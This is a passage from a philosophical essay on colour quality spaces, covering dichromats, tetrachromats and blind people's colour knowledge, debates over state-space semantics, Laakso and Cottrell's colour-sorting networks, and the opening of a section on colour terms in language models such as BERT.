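This seems to be the best reply available, but it makes the explanation depend on the rule rather than the homomorphism, and there is still little evidence for such a rule. Fink and colleagues point to studies in which the size of V1 or of parietal cortex predicts how quickly a person's perception alternates when each eye sees a different picture. These studies link individual brains to individual experience, but they concern timing, whereas a quality space is about similarity. Brouwer and Heeger's success with left-out colours is more relevant, since the arrangement of seven hues in V4 was enough to locate an eighth. However, they recovered the colour on the screen and had no separate record of how it looked to participants.

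Even if distance in V4 turned out to determine how similar colours look to people, anyone applying the rule to a machine would still need a reason to think that distance between a network's activations plays the same role.

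## Dichromats, tetrachromats and people born blind

Some perceivers have colour spaces with fewer or more dimensions than most people's. Dichromats, who have a common form of colour blindness, lack one of the usual dimensions. Many birds, and perhaps a few people, have an extra one. Nobody doubts that dichromats have experiences, so we can ask what a partial match in structure shows about shared experience without first settling whether there is any experience to share. Many people born blind present the reverse case, since they know how colours are related but have never seen one.

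### From three dimensions to two

The normal human eye has three types of cone cell, which respond most strongly to long (L), middle (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Three numbers, one for each type, describe the effect of any light on the cones, and two lights with the same three numbers look alike under the same conditions. Red-green dichromats, about 2 per cent of men, lack either the L pigment (protanopes) or the M pigment (deuteranopes). A protanope has only the M and S values, which is equivalent to projecting the three-dimensional cone space onto a plane. Lights that differ only in L lie along a line in the full space, called a confusion line, which the projection shrinks to a point.

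Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, give an example. Most people see light of about 495 nanometres as bluish green, but a protanope, who has no working L cones, cannot tell it from white. If we choose units in which white has the cone values (L, M, S) = (1, 1, 1), then on standard estimates of cone sensitivity the bluish green, at a suitable brightness, has values of about (0.5, 1, 1). A trichromat, who has all three cone types, can use the difference in L, but a protanope has only the M and S values, which are (1, 1) for both lights. Deep red light stimulates the L cones and has little effect on the others. If we add enough of it to the bluish green to raise L by 0.5, a trichromat sees white and a protanope sees no change.

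Cone space represents which lights match, not how they look. Similarity judgements come closer to capturing a quality space, and the space they produce collapses in much the same way. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, had people rank pairs of colours by similarity. Multidimensional scaling turned the rankings of people with normal vision into the familiar hue circle. When colour-blind participants ranked colours they could see, the circle collapsed along its red-green dimension.

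If we keep only the yellow-blue coordinate of the four hues in the opening example, yellow sits at 1, blue at −1, and red and green both at 0. Yellow and blue are still 2 apart, but the distance between neighbouring hues falls from 1.41 to 1 and the distance between red and green falls from 2 to 0. No distance has grown, so the mapping from the trichromat's hues to the dichromat's is a homomorphism, but it preserves just one of the six distances.

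The loss may not be confined to the eye. A rotating black and white pattern called Benham's disk makes people see faint colours, and one explanation is that the flicker produces the neural activity that cone signals normally cause. If so, a colour-blind person whose brain has an intact red-green system might see the missing colours on the disk. *Multidimensional scaling of subjective colors by color-blind observers* compared people's judgements of how similar such colours looked. The judgements of six people with normal vision gave roughly the hue circle, while those of five people with red-green deficiencies gave a space compressed along the red-green axis.

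### How things look to a dichromat

We cannot infer how colours look to a dichromat from which ones they confuse. Byrne and Hilbert point out that, as far as matching experiments show, a green light might look to a dichromat the way an orange light looks to a trichromat, or grey, or some hue that trichromats never see. Similarity judgements suggest that dichromats see two opposed hues with a neutral point between them, but don't identify the hues. The distances along a line from yellow to blue would stay the same if the two ends were swapped or replaced with some other pair of hues.

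Asking dichromats what they see is of limited help, because they learn the same colour words as everyone else and call tomatoes red and grass green. The chemist John Dalton knew a good deal about the theory of light before he noticed, in 1792, that a pink geranium looked sky-blue to him by day and red by candlelight. William Pole, a Victorian engineer who was also colour-blind, went round a printed hue circle and reported only yellow, blue and grey. Judd (1948), in *Color Perceptions of Deuteranopic and Protanopic Observers*, calls this a conjecture that later evidence happened to support. In 1911 Edridge-Green used the same kind of argument to "prove" that red-green dichromats see red and violet.

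Pole's description fits what Byrne and Hilbert call the standard reduction view, that dichromats see yellow, blue and the greys but no other hues. The best evidence for it comes from people with one dichromatic eye and one roughly normal eye, who can compare the two. Judd found 37 cases of colour defects in one eye in the medical literature, although many followed injuries or involved other kinds of defect. From the relevant cases, he concluded that red-green dichromats see a yellow and a blue close to those a normal eye sees in light of 575 and 470 nanometres.

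Byrne and Hilbert accept that these cases favour the reduction view but list several weaknesses. The "normal" eye was often somewhat abnormal. People may also accept a match between two colours that are merely alike in some striking way. More seriously, the brain of someone with one normal eye developed with signals from three types of cone, so it may represent even the dichromatic eye's signals in the ordinary trichromatic way. If so, the person's reports are weak evidence about people with two dichromatic eyes.

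The reduction view also makes dichromats wrong about the hues of most things they see. A satsuma is orange, but on this view it looks pure yellow to a protanope. The alien view, on which dichromats see hues unknown to trichromats, would avoid this, but Byrne and Hilbert prefer to revise the reduction view. Human vision combines a red-green signal with a yellow-blue signal. They argue that a positive yellow-blue signal means only that a fruit is *yellowish*, which is true of oranges, lemons and limes, and not that it is yellow, as people have assumed. If it meant yellow, and a positive red-green signal meant red, then seeing something as orange would be seeing it as both yellow and red, and orange things are neither.

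On their revised view, a dichromat looking at a satsuma sees yellowishness and nothing more definite. A trichromat also sees yellowishness, but always as part of a definite hue such as orange or lemon yellow. She might see the same satsuma as 40 per cent reddish and 60 per cent yellowish.

### Whether a trichromat shares the dichromat's experience

A trichromat's colour space contains a dichromat's as a projection, at least roughly, because ignoring red-green differences leaves the dichromat's arrangement of colours. Whether the trichromat shares the dichromat's colour experience depends on which of the three accounts of that experience is true, and the projection can't show which one is, because it is the same on all three.

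If the standard reduction view is right, the protanope's yellows, blues and greys are among the colours the trichromat can see, and the distances between them are about the same for both, so his colour space is nearly embedded in hers. She could have his experience of the satsuma by looking at something pure yellow, though not by looking at the satsuma. The embedding is incomplete because, as Byrne and Hilbert note, some violet lights must look to a protanope like a more saturated blue than any trichromat ever sees.

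On the revised view, she shares an ingredient with him. Yellowishness is present in her experience of oranges and lemons, but she never experiences yellowishness by itself. This seems to me the most natural reading of a projection match in general, and sharing an ingredient is weaker than sharing an experience. On the alien view, she shares no hues with him. A contributor to the colour-science column Hue Angles (2013) likewise questioned whether trichromats can know what dichromats see, despite the many computer programs meant to simulate it.

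The choice between the standard and revised views depends partly on whether a dichromat's brain has a red-green channel that is permanently set to neutral, or no such channel. Byrne and Hilbert say that if he has the channel, he would see the satsuma as yellow with no red or green in it, which is pure yellow. If he has no such channel, he sees it only as yellowish. All his colours would have the same value in the neutral channel, so it would not affect the distances between them, and someone who compared only distances could not tell the two cases apart.

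Byrne and Hilbert think the evidence favours a missing or unused channel. Visual systems tend to ignore constant signals, which is why we don't see the shadows of the blood vessels in our own eyes. They also cite an experiment in which researchers added a third cone pigment to some of the cones of adult dichromatic squirrel monkeys. The monkeys gained trichromatic vision as soon as the cones began making the pigment. This suggests that colour channels form partly in response to incoming signals, rather than already existing in every brain.

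### Adding a fourth dimension

Many birds have a fourth type of cone, sensitive to ultraviolet or violet light. A bird may have this cone without using it as a separate dimension of colour, so researchers need to test which colours it can tell apart. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (2020), Stoddard and colleagues placed coloured lights beside two feeders, one with sugar water and the other with plain water. Hummingbirds learned to distinguish green light from a mixture of green and ultraviolet, though the two look the same to people.

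The candidates for human tetrachromacy are women who carry a gene for an altered cone pigment on one of their two X chromosomes, and so can have four types of cone. Jordan and colleagues, in *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (2010), tested 24 women who were certain to carry the gene for deuteranomaly, a mild red-green deficiency. One of them behaved like a tetrachromat on every test. Fink and colleagues cite other research in which women with four pigments picked out more unique hues than trichromats did. Counting hues is weaker evidence than a matching test, because a person might pick out more hues by dividing the same three-dimensional color space more finely.

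A tetrachromat's colour space could contain human colour structure either as an embedding or only as a projection match. Suppose for simplicity that a bird's space is ours with an ultraviolet coordinate added at right angles. If none of the surfaces reflects ultraviolet, that coordinate is always zero and the human structure is embedded in the bird's. Real petals and feathers differ in how much ultraviolet they reflect. If the yellow and blue samples reflected it strongly and the red and green ones did not, red could end up closer to green than to yellow for the bird, as it did with the alternating coordinates earlier. The bird's space would then contain the human structure only as a projection match.

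Two flowers can look the same red to us but have ultraviolet values of 0 and 2, which puts them further apart for the bird than red and yellow are for us. Each human colour therefore corresponds to a line of bird colours. To embed human colour space in the bird's, we have to choose one point on each line. The obvious choice is to use the same ultraviolet value throughout, but the resulting slice may have no special importance for the bird.

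The simplification also ignores that birds' other cones differ from ours in their sensitivity, and that the brain may combine four signals differently from three. The hummingbird experiment shows that two lights look different, but not how different they look compared with other pairs. To find out whether a bird's colour space contains ours, researchers would need something like a full table of similarity judgements from birds. The woman who passed Jordan's tests could give such judgements verbally.

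### Phenomenal holism and its denial

Fink and colleagues infer from structuralism that the structure as a whole determines every experience in it, a conclusion they call phenomenal holism. On their view, a red-green dichromat misses out on red and green and also experiences every other colour differently from us, including blue and yellow, because each has different relations to the rest. A tetrachromat's colour experiences would also all differ from ours.

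Fink and colleagues compare this with meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on the meanings of all the other words in the language. One objection to meaning holism is that two speakers would hardly ever mean the same thing. Fink and colleagues willingly accept the parallel result for experience, since people's retinas and visual cortices vary. This is why they want researchers to map each person's quality space first.

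At the other extreme is the classical view of qualia, on which each experience has an intrinsic character. On this view, a person could in principle experience only one colour in their whole life and still know which one it was. Yellow would then be the same for a dichromat, a trichromat and a bird, provided each had an experience with that character. To reject holism, though, one need only hold that a set of qualities can keep its character when others join it. Byrne and Hilbert's yellowishness, for example, survives gaining or losing a red-green dimension, and they explain it by what the visual system represents rather than by an intrinsic feel.

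An argument for holism from the nature of the hues needs an extra premise. Most philosophers who discuss the matter agree that yellow has to be more similar to orange than to blue; a colour that wasn't would not be yellow. But as Byrne and Hilbert point out, this doesn't imply that everyone who sees yellow must be able to see orange. Yellow may have its place among the hues whether or not a given person can see the others. The extra premise is that only relations among experiences available to that person count, and someone who thinks of hues as positions in a space common to all perceivers can reasonably reject it.

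Holists have a good answer to the apparent counterexample of people with one dichromatic eye. These people see a yellow with that eye that matches a yellow they see with the normal one. Holists can say that a person has one colour space, not one for each eye, and that in these people it is trichromatic. The dichromatic eye gives access to fewer points in that space. Holism therefore predicts the match too. Byrne and Hilbert distrust the evidence for much the same reason.

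A better test would involve someone whose whole colour space changed. People sometimes lose a dimension of colour vision through disease, but Byrne and Hilbert found no useful reports of how the remaining colours changed. The loss is usually slow and often affects other parts of vision. The squirrel monkeys gained a dimension quickly but could not say whether blue still looked the same. Researchers could compare how similar such an animal finds blue and yellow before and after treatment. Even if that similarity stayed the same, a strict holist could insist that both colours had changed, because each now had new neighbours in the colour space.

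This makes strict holism hard to test, and the view also has some odd results. In some South American monkeys, males are dichromats while many females are trichromats. Under strict holism, a dichromat brother and his trichromat sister would have no colour experience in common, even if their yellows and blues agreed in every relation they both had. It seems better to treat sameness as a matter of degree. For the four hues, losing the red-green axis changes five of the six distances, while adding an ultraviolet dimension in which all four have the same value changes none. Strict holism treats both as changes to every colour, but a graded version allows that the second perceiver has far more in common with us.

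### One domain or the whole mind

Fink and colleagues state holism in two ways. In one place they say that an experience depends on its relations to all the others in its domain, such as colour, and elsewhere that it depends on its relations to all other experiences. On the second version, a woman who loses her sense of smell also loses the red she used to see, even if she notices no change in how red things look. A defender could reply that her memory of red would change too, so she would have nothing to compare her new experience with, but then it is unclear what could count against the claim.

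The restricted version needs a criterion for where a domain ends. The earlier suggestion, following Fleming and Shea, was that two qualities belong to the same domain if people can compare similarities across them. People can easily say that red is more like orange than orange is like green, so red-green and yellow-blue belong to one domain, and a dichromat has lost part of it. If people can't make such comparisons between smells and colours, losing one leaves the structure of the other intact. The restricted version seems the more plausible of the two, provided that this criterion is right.

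Some relations do connect colours with the qualities of other senses. People match musical tones to colours fairly consistently, for example, and a structuralist might use such matches to help identify which quality is red. But people can acquire many of these matches without seeing colours. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani had people match tones of different pitch to colour names. The choices of people born blind resembled those of people with normal colour vision, except that the blind participants did not distinguish red from green. *Exploring touch-colour associations in achromatopsia* describes M.S., a person without colour vision, whose pairings of textures with colour words were very similar to those of 17 controls. The agreement disappeared when M.S. had to choose among coloured patches instead.

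### Colour knowledge in people born blind

Research on how blind people judge colour similarity goes back to the 1970s, and the early results conflicted. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics* (Marmor, 1978) describes an earlier version of Shepard and Cooper's study with 14 sighted, 11 colour-blind and 6 congenitally blind people. They judged the similarity of all 36 pairs of nine colour names, such as red, gold and turquoise. The judgements of the sighted and colour-blind groups both formed a hue circle. Those of the blind group mostly formed two clusters, warm and cool colours, with almost no trace of a circle, and differed a good deal from person to person. In the report published in 1992, every totally blind participant likewise fell outside the range of those with normal colour vision.

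Marmor used larger groups: 16 students who had been blind since birth or early infancy, 16 who had gone blind at an average age of about 15, and 16 with normal sight. They ranked the same 36 pairs, on cards in print or braille. This time all three groups' rankings produced a circle in roughly the right order, although the early-blind group swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet.

| Group | Variance that a two-dimensional map accounted for |
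|---|---|
| Sighted | 79 per cent |
| Blind from about age 15 | 72 per cent |
| Blind from birth or early infancy | 44 per cent |

The lower figure for the early blind partly reflects how much they varied. Their group's map explained 83 per cent of the variance in one person's rankings but only 8 per cent in another's. The sighted group's map explained at least 66 per cent for every sighted person, so some people who had never seen a colour had more orderly colour knowledge than some sighted people. Higher verbal IQ scores went with a better fit in all three groups.

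Ten of the early-blind students said they had not used a model such as the spectrum or colour wheel, and five said they had, but both groups' rankings produced a circle. The students said they had learned how colours relate from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress to please sighted people.

Later studies have mostly supported Marmor. Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind “See” Colour*, found that people born blind and people who lost their sight later both arranged colour names in an approximate hue circle. Barratt's 2021 article *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* describes research by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted people. Neuroscience News reports that the blind participants also understood why two bananas are likely to be the same colour, so their knowledge went beyond a list of facts. Jonauskaite,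 Gierlinger and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten blind people and one person without colour vision for *Non-visual colour*, and found that all of them had detailed knowledge of colour.

### Why this is a problem, and what a structuralist can say

A person born blind whose knowledge of colour includes an orderly hue circle seems to be a counterexample to the claim that a system has colour experience whenever human colour structure is embedded somewhere in it. The circle is embedded in a much larger body of knowledge, as the claim requires, yet the person has never experienced a colour. A general lack of consciousness might explain why a machine that learned colour words from text has no colour experience, but it can't explain this case, because the blind person is plainly conscious.

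A structuralist might object that the match isn't good enough. Nine names are a very coarse sample of colour space. *Semantic and Perceptual Representations of Color* (Sayim and Jameson, 2005) cites estimates of about 6 million colours in perception and perhaps 30 in the space people use to think about colour. The published maps also reduce people's rankings to two dimensions, so they do not establish an embedding by the strict definition. The objection succeeds against the existing data, but the underlying problem remains. A blind colour scientist could memorise the CIELAB coordinates of thousands of colours and work out the distance between any two, which would give her a much better match, but she still would not see red.

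A stronger answer is that the structure has to hold among *experiences*, while the blind person's circle holds among concepts. Dichromats provide good evidence that the two structures can differ, because one person can have both. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants produced a normal circle when they judged colour names and a flattened one when they judged the colours themselves. Saysani found that severe dichromats gave the usual collapsed map for plain coloured cards, but the red-green dimension expanded when he printed the colour names on the cards. The cards still reflected the same light, so participants' knowledge of the words was influencing their judgements.

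Sayim and Jameson argue that people have one representation for colour words and another for how colours look, with a flexible link between them. They had 47 people name a reddish tile and a greenish tile twice, a few minutes apart, with different surrounding tiles each time. Only 21 per cent gave the reddish tile the same name both times, and 23 per cent did so for the greenish one. Brain imaging offers some support. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reports work by Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues in which people born blind processed "red" in the same brain areas as "justice", areas that handle information acquired through language. Caramazza called the answer far from definitive.

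This reply defends structuralism about experience, which is only a claim about how experiences relate to each other, but it doesn't defend the claim that an embedding suffices. To apply the reply, the structuralist must already know which states are experiences and which are concepts. A hue circle has the same structure in either case, so telling them apart requires something else.

One candidate is the link to light. Marmor notes that people born blind can learn how colour words relate to each other but not how to tell by sight which things the words apply to. One could therefore count a state as part of a quality space only if it changes with the colour in front of the person. But that would exclude dreamt and hallucinated colours, which Fink and colleagues want their account to cover. A structuralist could require the connection to hold in general rather than on every occasion, but colour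 experience would then depend on more than relations among experiences.

The other candidate is more structure. People see red in a particular place, with a shape and a brightness, next to other things. A blind person's concept of red has no position in a visual field. If those relations are part of what makes an experience one of red, the blind person's hue circle lacks them, and a structuralist can explain the difference in structural terms. But the structuralist can then no longer treat colour as a self-contained domain. A perfect match in hue, lightness and saturation would not be enough, and one would have to compare at least the rest of vision too.

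## Small colour-sorting networks of unequal size

A dichromat's colour space has fewer dimensions than a trichromat's, but their eyes and brains are otherwise much alike. Two artificial networks may have different inputs, different numbers of units and no corresponding units, so it is less obvious what it would mean for them to share a structure. Philosophers first argued about this when discussing meaning, and only later applied the results to experience.

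### Concepts as positions

In the late 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland began to argue that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space. This space has one dimension for each unit in a layer of the network, so a single point represents the activity of the whole layer at any moment. Nearby points stand for things the network treats as similar. In the later version of this view, two networks share their concepts when the corresponding points form the same shape.

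Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss Churchland's example of faces. Each face has a place in a space whose dimensions are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie near each other. Churchland drew three dimensions for simplicity but thought people probably use at least twenty. Part of the appeal of this approach was that people could understand each other if their concepts were similar, even if they weren't identical.

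Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had attacked this view, which they called state-space semantics, in 1992. They pointed out that positions in a space mean nothing until someone says what the dimensions are. If we replace nose width with the person's weight as a dimension, distances in the space will no longer predict which faces look alike.

They also saw no principled way to decide which dimensions count. We could place apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, but we could also place red in a space of fruits, because a typical red is the red of apples. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the theory explains how concepts are related given the dimensions, but not how the dimensions are related to each other. If every concept had its own dimension, the space wouldn't explain how any of the concepts are related.

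Churchland came to think that a dimension gets its meaning from causal links to the world. It can't get its meaning from its position in some further space, because we would need another space to interpret that one, and so on. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a link to red things is enough to give the redness dimension its meaning, a link to dogs shouldn't be enough for the concept of a dog, in which case the space is not needed.

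Fodor and Lepore's last objection concerns unequal spaces. Suppose your concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and mine doesn't because I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension that mine lacks. Two people might also share a dimension but weight it differently, as when one thinks being well read matters for philosophers and the other thinks it matters for engineers. Fodor and Lepore say that similarity between concepts is undefined when their spaces have different dimensions. To establish that two spaces are the same, we would first have to establish that their dimensions mean the same, and the theory was supposed to avoid the problem of sameness of meaning.

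The objections assume that dimensions can be labelled. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024), which applies them to current word-vector models, notes that Fodor and Lepore imagine one dimension standing for blueness, say, and another for height. If a network's individual dimensions have no such meanings, the theory doesn't have to explain what each one means. We would still need a way to compare two networks without using labels.

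### Sorting 627 colour samples

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed ignoring the dimensions of two spaces and comparing only the distances between points within each. On their account, a point in one space represents the same thing as a point in the other if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. Researchers already compared networks by drawing tree diagrams that grouped nearby points and seeing whether the diagrams looked alike, but they had no accepted way to measure the similarity.

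Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had an input layer, one hidden layer and five output units, one for each colour. The samples came from a database that recorded the light from each one at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. They encoded the samples as inputs in four ways, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species.

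| Encoding | Input units | What the network received |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | readings at 12 of the wavelengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 readings as eight-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | each of the 12 readings as a bump of activity spread over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no measurement of light. It is still somewhat useful for the task because the list was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. But samples that are adjacent in the list are not always close in the encoding. Sample 459 is very close to sample 458 but far from sample 460, because the last digit drops from 9 to 0.

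In the first experiment every network had three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, starting each from different random connection weights, and recorded the hidden layer's response to every sample. For each network, they listed the distances between the responses to all 196,251 pairs of the 627 samples. They then correlated these lists for each pair of networks, which amounts to representational similarity analysis.

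Networks trained on the same encoding agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87. Those trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings also agreed with each other, with correlations above 0.8. Distances between inputs in the real and Gaussian encodings already had a correlation of nearly 1, which makes the agreement between those networks less impressive. Binary input distances had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the other two, so training had increased the agreement there. Sequential input distances had almost no correlation with the rest. Training improved the agreement, but it remained somewhat lower than among the other three.

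The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from one to ten units. It used only two encodings, the real one (now with all 61 readings) and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations.

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Between networks with different numbers of hidden units (3 to 10) | 0.934 | 0.934 |
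| Between ten networks with five hidden units each | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Between a network's hidden layer and its own inputs (3 to 10 hidden units) | 0.232 | 0.333 |

A network with three hidden units therefore resembled one with ten about as closely as two networks of the same size resembled each other. The low figures in the last row show that the hidden layers had not merely copied their inputs. But the correlation between the two encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think a shorter period of training was the most likely cause, but they didn't test this. They made the same case in a longer article in 2000, using a score based on the rank order of the distances.

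### Churchland's reply and the rejoinder

Churchland had seen this work before its publication, and in 1998 he called it a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Two activation spaces could have different axes, and different numbers of them, while their points kept the same relative distances. He also argued geometrically that if two spaces of different dimension both contain a solid of the same shape, each must contain a flat region with just enough dimensions to hold it, and one can compare the solids within those regions. In the terms used here, he was arguing that a shared part is enough for comparison, whatever else the larger space contains.

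Fodor and Lepore replied that he had answered a different question. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position records how active each one is. In a semantic space the dimensions are properties, such as hardness, and a position records what someone believes about a thing. A method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes need not match what those states mean. Physicalism doesn't guarantee that the meanings match either, since it implies at most that brain states of the very same kind have the same meaning, not that corresponding states in two different brains do.

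This is a fair complaint about the inference. Laakso and Cottrell measured activity, and their result bears on meaning only if distances between activity patterns capture meaning, a premise they take from Churchland.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that even in a semantic space, sharing a part would not be enough for two people to have similar concepts. Suppose I think about things using only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You have these too, and you put rocks exactly where I do on all three. But you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you believe that rocks are more animate than turtles. It seems wrong to say that we have similar concepts of a rock, although your space contains all of mine. They make the same point about Homer, who knew that water was wet and drinkable but had none of the theory that our concept of water belongs to.

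Fodor and Lepore's example works against Churchland's geometrical argument but not against a comparison of all the distances. Suppose that in my space a rock is 1 unit from a brick and 2 from a turtle. Your space matches mine on our three shared dimensions but adds animacy, on which you score bricks 0, turtles 3 and rocks 4. For you, a rock is √(1 + 16), or 4.12, from a brick and √(4 + 1), or 2.24, from a turtle. You therefore think rocks are more like turtles than like bricks. A score that included every dimension would show this disagreement, but Churchland's comparison within the shared dimensions would not. Fodor and Lepore treat the two methods as one, probably because Churchland did, but his method tests for a projection match, while comparing all the distances can distinguish a projection match from an embedding.

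A small change to the example makes it harder to answer. Suppose you believe that everything, including bricks, is equally animate, and you give every item a score of 4. All your distances are the same as mine, so my space is embedded in yours in the strict sense and the correlation is 1. Yet you believe that bricks are alive and I don't, which looks like a difference in our concepts that distances can't reveal. A structuralist about experience can accept this more easily than a theorist of meaning can, by denying that a value shared by every quality could affect what any of them is like. The dispute over whether a dichromat has a red-green channel permanently set to neutral suggests that not everyone would agree.

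Fodor and Lepore doubt that embedding preserves even the kind of brain state. They imagine a group of neurons in which a certain pattern of activity makes an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might cause something else, or nothing, depending on what the other neurons did with it. A table of distances can't settle this worry, because two networks could have all the same distances even if later stages use the pattern in one and ignore it in the other.

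### What a high correlation can hide

Much of the 0.93 correlation could come from the five categories alone, so it need not mean that the networks had found the same colour space. For example, one network might squeeze the samples of each colour into a tight bunch and place the five bunches at the corners of a regular pentagon, in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple. A second might do the same in the order red, green, purple, yellow, blue, so that colours next to each other in the first network are never next to each other in the second. The correlation is −1 if we compare only the ten distances between bunches. It rises to about 0.56 when we include every pair of samples, as Laakso and Cottrell did, because a fifth of the pairs belong to the same bunch and so lie close together in both networks.

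The correlations were well above 0.56, but that doesn't show that the networks ordered the hues in the same way. A network with four or more hidden units can place all five bunches at equal distances from each other. Two networks that did this would have a perfect correlation, yet neither would represent orange-like reds as closer to yellow than to blue, or purple as closer to blue than to green. Nothing in the training favoured such an order, since it treated every confusion between two colours as equally wrong. The networks' tree diagrams did group colours in ways that look natural to people, which is some evidence of further structure.

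If the five points were equidistant, their distances would also not determine which cluster was which, because all 120 ways of rearranging the points preserve every distance. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each point with the sample that produced it, so their method relies on causal links to the samples as well as on distances. Churchland's 1998 account likewise made a point's content depend partly on its causal relations to the world. Fodor and Lepore can then ask again whether the causal links are enough by themselves. A possible answer is that the links determine which colour a point stands for, while the distances determine how the network represents that colour's relations to others.

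Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to a wider range of networks and compared them directly with people. His colour networks had similar structures, which matched the structure of human colour judgements. Networks that sorted faces were less consistent with one another, and the relations they represented among faces sometimes seemed to reflect accidents of the task rather than any likeness a person would recognise. So the similarity among the colour networks may be partly due to the colour samples, and we shouldn't assume that networks trained on the same task will always have similar structures.

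A network's starting weights also affect its internal geometry. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), two networks that started from different small random weights learned very different internal representations, but their tables of similarities were nearly identical. When the initial weights were large, the tables differed too. Similarities inside a network matched similarities in its behaviour only in the networks that learned most economically. Two networks can therefore do the same job with different internal geometry, so someone who thinks the geometry determines experience would have to say that we can learn little from their behaviour about which experiences, if any, they share.

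Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how comparing tables of dissimilarities can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism when the systems are complex and the stimuli have many dimensions. The network that received only list numbers is a simple example of why caution is needed. Any colour structure it acquired came from the order of the list and from the labels people had given the samples, much as a person born blind can learn the order of the hues from people who see them.

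There is another reason to doubt that we should compare raw distances. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from the idea that a measure of similarity should ignore any change to a representation that doesn't affect the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. Raw distances don't meet this requirement. If nothing caps a unit's activity, we can make the unit 1.5 times as active and divide its outgoing weights by 1.5 without changing the network's outputs. If that unit carried the red-green axis of a hue circle, this would stretch the circle and lower its correlation with the original to 0.75, as in the earlier example. Whether this counts as a change in the network's quality space depends on whether the distances matter in themselves or only through what later units do with them.

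Researchers have since produced many other ways of comparing representations, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as still trying to work out what it means for two neural systems to be alike. Laakso and Cottrell showed that a similarity score exists for spaces of unequal dimension and that trained networks can do well on it. This refutes the claim that no such comparison is possible, at least for neural spaces. They called the score a criterion of similar content, but that depends on the extra premise about distances and meaning. They claimed nothing about experience, and said at the outset that we may not be able to compare experiences at all.

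### More units, but little else to represent

Laakso and Cottrell's larger networks had up to seven more hidden units than the smallest successful ones, and the extra units hardly affected the score. These units count towards the distances being compared, so they must have contributed in a way that left the overall pattern much as it was. The result therefore does not show that comparing all the distances makes surplus dimensions harmless.

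The simplest way for a larger network to have the same relative distances as a smaller one is to duplicate its units. If a network has two copies of each of three hidden units, every squared distance doubles, so every distance is √2 times as long and the correlation with the three-unit network is still 1. The six units hold no more information than the three. Something similar, though less exact, probably happened in the experiment, since the networks had only one task and their extra units could represent only the same five colours.

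Suppose instead that a network has to report both the colour of each sample and whether it is glossy or matt. The network places the five colours 1 unit apart and separates glossy samples from matt ones by a distance g along a further dimension. Half the samples of each colour are glossy. When g is 1, so that gloss matters as much as colour, the correlation with a network that represents only colour falls from 1 to about 0.70. When g is 2, it falls to about 0.33, although the colour structure is still intact and a linear probe could recover it exactly.

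If we test the same network using only matt samples, the correlation returns to 1, because the gloss dimension is still present but has the same value for every item. So whether the network contains the colour structure as an embedding or only as a projection match depends on which samples we choose. To judge whether it shares a human colour space, we have to decide whether a glossy red and a matt red should count as one item or two. People can see the difference between them, but the usual map of colours leaves it out.

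## Colour words in language models

Unlike the colour-sorting networks, a language model that learns only from text receives no measurements of light. It splits text into words or pieces of words, gives each piece a fixed initial vector, and passes these vectors through layers that adjust them to the surrounding text. Anything it represents about colour comes from how people write about it, which is also how people born blind learn the order of the hues. Researchers have compared these models with human colour space in several ways, with results ranging from almost no agreement to a nearly perfect match. Much of that range comes from how each method treats the other dimensions of the model's representation.

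### Eighteen words and 330 chips

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are tiny by present standards. Their human data came from an earlier study in which 51 people named each of 330 Munsell chips, standard colour samples with known CIELAB coordinates. They kept the 18 single-word colour terms that participants used most often, and extracted a vector for each term from each model. In one condition, the vectors came from short controlled sentences that combined the colour terms with the names of objects.

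Their first test was RSA, which compared distances in CIELAB with distances between the model's vectors. The second was a linear probe that predicted a chip's CIELAB coordinates from a vector for that chip. A chip is not a word, so they gave each chip a mean of the 18 term vectors, weighted by the share of people who used each term for it. If 60 per cent of people called a chip "blue" and 40 per cent called it "green", its vector was 0.6 times the vector for "blue" plus 0.4 times the vector for "green". They divided the chips into six groups and tested the probe on each group after fitting it on the other five.

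They reported the probe's success as selectivity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this measure because a probe can do well by learning a task for itself instead of finding something already present in the representation. It is

selectivity = performance on the real task − performance on a control task.

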